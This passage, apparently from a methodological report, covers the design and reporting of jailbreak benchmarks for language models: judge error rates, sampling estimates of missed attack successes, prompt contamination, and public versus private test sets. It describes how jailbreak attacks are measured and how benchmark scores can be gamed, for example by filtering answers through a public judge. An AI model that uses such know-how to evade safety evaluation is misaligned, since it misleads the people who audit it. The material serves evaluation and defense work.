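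Each extra mechanism takes time to add, because someone has to write working code and tune it. The benchmark will still miss attacks that nobody has invented yet and any that its builders exclude from the start. The MLCommons benchmark, for instance, doesn't cover long conversations, images or models that use tools. Variety among the contributors doesn't guarantee fairness either. AQUAINT's pool was biased even though its runs were unusually varied.

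### Separate models for building and scoring

A benchmark's results shouldn't include models that were used to build it, so MLCommons plans to keep a list of those models.

The drawback is that every model used to build the benchmark must be left out of the results. MLCommons picks the models it scores by how often people download them, so tuning attacks on the most popular models would exclude the ones readers care about most. Builders can use older models instead, but prompts that break an old model may not work on a new one.

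Relatives of the excluded models may still have an advantage or disadvantage. In the Jailbreak Distillation tests this effect was small, though those tests could have missed a bias of two or three points. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, suggest comparing any model that may have benefited from how the prompts were written with models that had no part in writing them, and dropping the machine-written prompts if the advantage is unfair. A good score alone doesn't show an unfair advantage, since the model may simply be safer, so the comparison also needs prompts from another source. If a model's ASR is ten points below average on prompts it helped to write but average on prompts from other sources, the ten-point gap is probably due to an unfair advantage.

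### Checking the judge on each attack family

Benchmark builders need to measure the judge's error rates separately for each attack family, which takes a lot of labeling. Measuring an error rate of about 10% to within five percentage points takes about 140 labeled answers. Each family needs two such sets, one of real successes and one of failures, so eight families require about 2,200 answers, or 74 hours of labeling at two minutes each. Labeling takes even longer when successes are rare. If an attack works 10% of the time, people would have to read about 1,400 of its answers to find 140 successes.

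Builders can save some of this effort by grouping the answers by the judge's verdict before sampling. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in information retrieval with three language models as judges. The study grouped each model's relevance judgments by label, then sampled from every group in proportion to its size. Estimating how well a model agreed with people took up to 85% fewer human labels this way than with simple random sampling. The label also predicted the model's mistakes better than the probability the model assigned to it. The 85% is a best case for overall agreement, and estimating a separate error rate for each attack family would take more labels.

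Human labels also contain errors. In *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, Carterette and Soboroff found that average scores changed little when some assessors made systematic mistakes, but system rankings could change a lot. Labelers can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. The nine MLCommons reviewers agreed closely on whether an answer was unsafe (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on whether it treated the harm as acceptable (0.54) and whether it gave usable help (0.63).

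Maple and colleagues noticed that the labels seemed to vary more with the model that produced the answer than with the person labeling it. They plan to use answers from more models next time.

### Judging newcomers when they arrive

A judge that did well on the original attacks may do badly on a new one, so it needs to be checked on each new attack before that attack is ranked. Nelson and colleagues did something similar for search systems by judging the documents that each newcomer added to the pool, which removed all 19 ranking errors caused by leaving out a family of systems. This result was close to guaranteed, because they had counted the errors against the complete pool, and judging the missing documents restores that pool. The work still shows that a pool can stay open to newcomers with a reasonable amount of judging. When they used the method to compare systems for a news service,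 overlap between systems reduced the number of judgments needed by 65% to 80%.

Jailbreak benchmarks are unlikely to see savings like these, because a new attack elicits new responses and few old labels will apply to them. If each new method needs 200 human labels and 20 methods are submitted a year, someone has to pay for 4,000 labels a year. Having submitters label their own results would be cheaper, but they would have a reason to label them generously.

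Chao and colleagues reserve the right to manually check attacks submitted to JailbreakBench and to flag those with many false positives. This can catch an attack whose score is too high, but not one whose score is too low because the judge misclassified some of its successes as failures.

### Estimating what the judge missed

An attack may produce thousands of rejected answers, too many for people to read. They can read a random sample instead, as long as they know each answer's chance of being in it. Lawyers use the same method when software searches a company's files for evidence. EDRM's *Application of Sampling to E-Discovery Search Result Evaluation* describes having people review a random sample of the rejected documents to estimate how many are relevant.

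Let yᵢ be 1 if sampled answer i is a real success and 0 if it isn't, and let πᵢ be the chance that the sample would include it. Then

estimated number of missed successes = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

This is the inverse-probability (Horvitz-Thompson) estimator. It weights each success in the sample to represent both itself and the similar answers nobody read.

Suppose the judge rejects 1,000 answers and people label a random 100 of them. Each answer has a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so each success people find counts as 10. If they find 4, the estimate is 40 missed successes.

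The usual 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about 3 to 77. The lower end can't be right, because people have already found 4. An exact interval, which suits small counts better, runs from about 11 to 99.

Suppose the judge also accepted 200 answers, and people read all of them and confirmed 180. The reported ASR per attempt is 200 out of 1,200, or 16.7%. Adding the estimated 40 successes the judge missed gives a corrected ASR of (180 + 40)/1,200, or 18.3%, with a range from 15.9% to 23.3%. The judge caught about 82% of the real successes, though that share could be anywhere from 65% to 94%. If a rival attack scored 20%, we couldn't tell from these labels which attack was better.

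#### Unequal chances

People can sample some answers at a higher rate than others. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 rejected answers are short refusals and 100 are long. People might label 50 of each, which gives each long answer a 1 in 2 chance of being labeled and each short one a 1 in 18 chance. If they find three successes among the long answers and one among the short ones, they would estimate 3 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 24 successes among the 1,000 rejected answers.

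Three-quarters of that estimate comes from a single answer. If people had missed it, the estimate would have been 6. Skipping the short refusals would save labels, but any successes among them would never be found. The estimator is unbiased only if every answer that might be a success has some chance of being selected. Pooling doesn't meet this condition, because documents outside the pool have no chance of selection.

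Answers to the same request also tend to be similar, so the ordinary confidence interval is too narrow when an attack makes many attempts. Benchmark builders can account for this by sampling whole requests first, then answers within each one.

#### How much labeling is enough

In *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Li and Kanoulas (2017) tested a sampling method on seven TREC collections. The method draws more documents from systems that have done well so far, and its estimator corrects for this preference. They also left out one research group at a time to see whether the judgments were fair to groups that had not contributed to them. Once they had sampled more than about 5% of the pool, their scores were closer to the true ones than those from two greedy methods, which look for relevant documents without any correction.

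When less than 5% of a pool was labeled, luck had too much influence. At that level, the greedy methods did better on collections with few relevant documents, but no method produced a reliably reusable collection. These pools held about 1,100 to 2,700 documents per topic, so 5% means roughly 60 to 130 labels for each of 50 topics.

Legal document review also requires large samples when relevant documents are rare. In *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, Dimm estimates that measuring recall usually requires reviewing a number of documents equal to about 400 divided by the share that are relevant. That yields about 400 relevant documents, enough to measure the share of them that a search found to within five percentage points. If 2% of an attack's answers were real successes, the same rule would call for 20,000 labels. Few benchmarks could label that many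 answers for every attack, so they should publish the wide interval a smaller sample gives instead of a single number.

### Sampling to compare rankings

Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues (2016), in *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions*, used the same idea to decide which of two search systems is better. They first tested it on single systems from TREC-8, with 250 judgments in all, an average of five per topic. They compared three ways of choosing which documents to judge: the top five for every topic, the top 100 for two or three random topics, or a random sample that favored documents near the top of the list. They estimated each system's DCG down to rank 100, and the ± figures show how much the estimates varied over 100 trials.

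| System | True score | Top five, every topic | Top 100, a few topics | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mds08a3 | 6.96 | 1.93 | 7.32 ± 5.05 | 6.86 ± 0.76 |
| weaver2 | 7.48 | 1.94 | 8.40 ± 6.59 | 7.53 ± 0.83 |
| nttd8ale | 9.01 | 2.41 | 8.79 ± 5.30 | 8.97 ± 0.87 |

Reading only the top five nearly erased the difference between the two weaker systems. Reading a few topics in full has no systematic error, but topics differ so much that a single trial would be useless. The random sample came close to the true scores on average, but its error was larger than the half-point gap between mds08a3 and weaver2.

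Sampling for the difference directly is more efficient. Suppose assessors draw n documents, with chance qᵢ of picking document i each time. If uᵢ is its relevance, and aᵢ and bᵢ are its weights in the scores of systems A and B, then

estimated difference = (1/n) × Σ uᵢ × (aᵢ − bᵢ) / qᵢ

When two systems are compared, a document with the same weight in both scores doesn't affect the difference between them. If the systems share eight of their top ten documents and the measure is precision at 10, assessors can ignore those eight and judge only the other four, two from each system. The best plan samples documents in proportion to their likely relevance times the difference in weight. On pairs of TREC systems with similar scores, the variance of the estimate was 1.45 with this plan and 6.60 with an older plan that sampled according to the average of the two weights.

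Schnabel and colleagues also developed plans for comparing several systems with a baseline and for ranking a whole group. Their plans generally cut the number of judgments needed by at least half. To make the judgments reusable, assessors give every document at least a small chance of being drawn and record that chance. This makes current estimates somewhat less precise but lets researchers use the same labels to score a later system without bias.

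Ranking judges by their accuracy on the same answers requires labels only for the answers on which they disagree, because any other answer affects every judge's score equally. In Wan and colleagues' test of eight judges, labeling the 112 answers on which the judges disagreed would have been enough to rank them. This method saves little labeling when comparing two attacks, because they rarely draw out identical answers.

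### Public or private test material

Outsiders can check a public benchmark. Golchin and Wetter could count the near-copies in AdvBench only because its requests are public. Chao and colleagues made JailbreakBench open because many earlier papers had withheld their prompts and websites that collected prompts had gone offline. Its archive includes the prompts, the answers and the judge's verdicts. Chao and colleagues argue that the archive gives attackers little new help, because the code for most attacks was already public and search engines can find most of the information the requests ask for. They also expect developers to use the archive to train safer models.

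The main objection to openness is that a model trained on the archive will score better on JailbreakBench whether or not it resists other attacks. Public prompts can also quickly stop working. After Chao and colleagues released the archive, the success rate of their string-search prompts on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. A popular hand-written template already failed on every request to those models, and they suspected a patch there too. A low ASR on a public prompt may mean only that the developer has blocked that prompt.

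A public judge has a similar weakness. As McGregor and colleagues point out, a developer who has the judge can use it to filter out every answer it would mark as unsafe. The model then gets a perfect safety score, even if it still gives harmful answers that the judge misses.

#### What BenchRisk measures

According to Maple and colleagues, McGregor and colleagues used their BenchRisk scoring system to find that most public benchmarks have near-zero longevity. BenchRisk covers 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users. Each starts with a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood of 1, and the benchmark earns points for precautions that reduce either. For example, unlimited test runs by developers have a severity of 0.8. Restricting the runs lowers the likelihood by 70%, which reduces the risk from 0.8 to 0.24 (0.8 × 0.3) and earns the benchmark 0.56 points.

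Of the 26 benchmarks, 20 scored 11 or less out of 100 on longevity. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety test, scored 75. The private version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, scored 52, and the public version scored 9.

These scores count precautions, many of which are forms of secrecy, so public benchmarks score low almost by definition. The scores don't measure how quickly a benchmark loses its usefulness. McGregor and colleagues did look at how quickly models caught up with people on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private ARC-AGI, but they considered the sample far too small to draw conclusions from.

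The ratings are also expert opinion. When five of the researchers rated one benchmark separately, their agreement was moderate (0.53). Some of the researchers had helped to build AILuminate, and several also worked on the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. The 26 benchmarks do not include HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT. The ease of training on public prompts is a stronger argument for keeping prompts private than BenchRisk's numbers are.

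#### What secrecy costs

MLCommons publishes its judge's stages, scoring rules and error rates, but only authorized auditors and researchers can see the rest. So far, a member organization has reviewed the attack code, which is a useful check but not an outside review. Readers know about the overlap with Qwen because MLCommons chose to disclose it.

Secrecy also limits which models a benchmark can score. Maple and colleagues tested only open-weight models, partly to control who kept copies of the prompts, so the results leave out most of the best-known chatbots.

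It is probably best to publish everything about how the benchmark was built and keep the current prompts and judge private. Outside auditors would need access to the private parts and the freedom to publish what they find about bias. A public practice set would let developers prepare, as AILuminate's does. If a model did much better on the practice set than on an equally hard private one, that would suggest it had been trained on the public prompts. MLCommons can't yet make this comparison for jailbreaks because version 1.0 took its requests from the practice set, but it plans to switch to the private set.

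### Renewal and comparisons over time

Even a private benchmark needs new material as attacks change and prompts leak, but each update makes old and new scores harder to compare. MLCommons reported an average Resilience Gap of 19.8 points for text models in version 0.5 and 7.57 points in version 1.0. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that models got safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. The three smaller models in version 1.0 averaged about 21 points, close to the old figure.

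Builders can make scores comparable across versions by testing a few of the same models on both. Suppose model A had an attack success rate of 20% on the old version and has 12% on the new one. If a new model also scores 12% on the new version, it is about as safe as A, but comparing its score with A's old 20% would make it look much safer.

One such anchor isn't enough, because a renewal can affect some models more than others. Several models from different developers would show whether the shift is uniform, provided none of them was used to build the new version. The builders should also be able to store and run these models themselves, because a company can update a closed model at any time. Chao and colleagues also found that running the same open model through a hosting company could change ASR by one to three points.

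It also helps to change one part of the benchmark at a time. If the builders have saved the old answers, they can rescore them with the new judge before changing the requests, which separates the judge's effect from that of the other changes. Automatic methods such as Jailbreak Distillation make new prompts easy to produce, but replacing every prompt changed the order of a few pairs of models. Differences between versions that are small enough to come from new prompts alone shouldn't count as progress.

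A benchmark update is also the best time to help methods that the previous version put at a disadvantage. Builders can add labeled answers from those methods to the judge's training data and invite the methods' designers to contribute. Newer methods will then need the same protection against a benchmark built partly from these contributions.

### A reporting checklist

Benchmark builders should report:

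1. The version and date, what has changed, and the scores of several anchor models on the old and new versions.
2. Which attacks, models and judges shaped each part of the benchmark, and which of them also appear in the results.
3. The attack mechanisms in the benchmark, those outside it, and any attack dropped because the judge couldn't score it.
4. The number of attempts per request and how they combine into a score.
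5. The judge's error rates for each attack family, with the number of human labels behind them and how well the labelers agreed.
6. An estimate of the successes the judge missed, with a confidence interval and the sampling chances.
7. How each attack family's score and rank change when the builders leave it out, next to the changes from rebuilding with nothing removed.
8. What is private, who may audit it, and who has done so.

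Authors of attack papers should report:

1. Every model and judge the attack used in its search, and any connection with those in the benchmark.
2. Whether they developed or tuned the attack on the benchmark's requests.
3. The number of attempts and queries for their attack and each rival, and the ASR from repeating the plain request as often.
4. The ASR under the benchmark's judge, under an unrelated judge, and from human labels on a random sample of accepted and rejected answers.
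5. The exact version of each target model, where it ran, and when.

Authors of defense papers should report:

1. Every attack, request and judge they used to train the defense or choose its settings.
2. The ASR for each attack family, including at least one the defense had never met, with the same attacks on the undefended model.
3. How often the model refuses harmless requests, both in plain wording and in the formats of the attacks.
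4. The result of an attack designed with knowledge of the defense.
5. Human labels on a sample of the defended model's answers, including some that the judge counted as safe.
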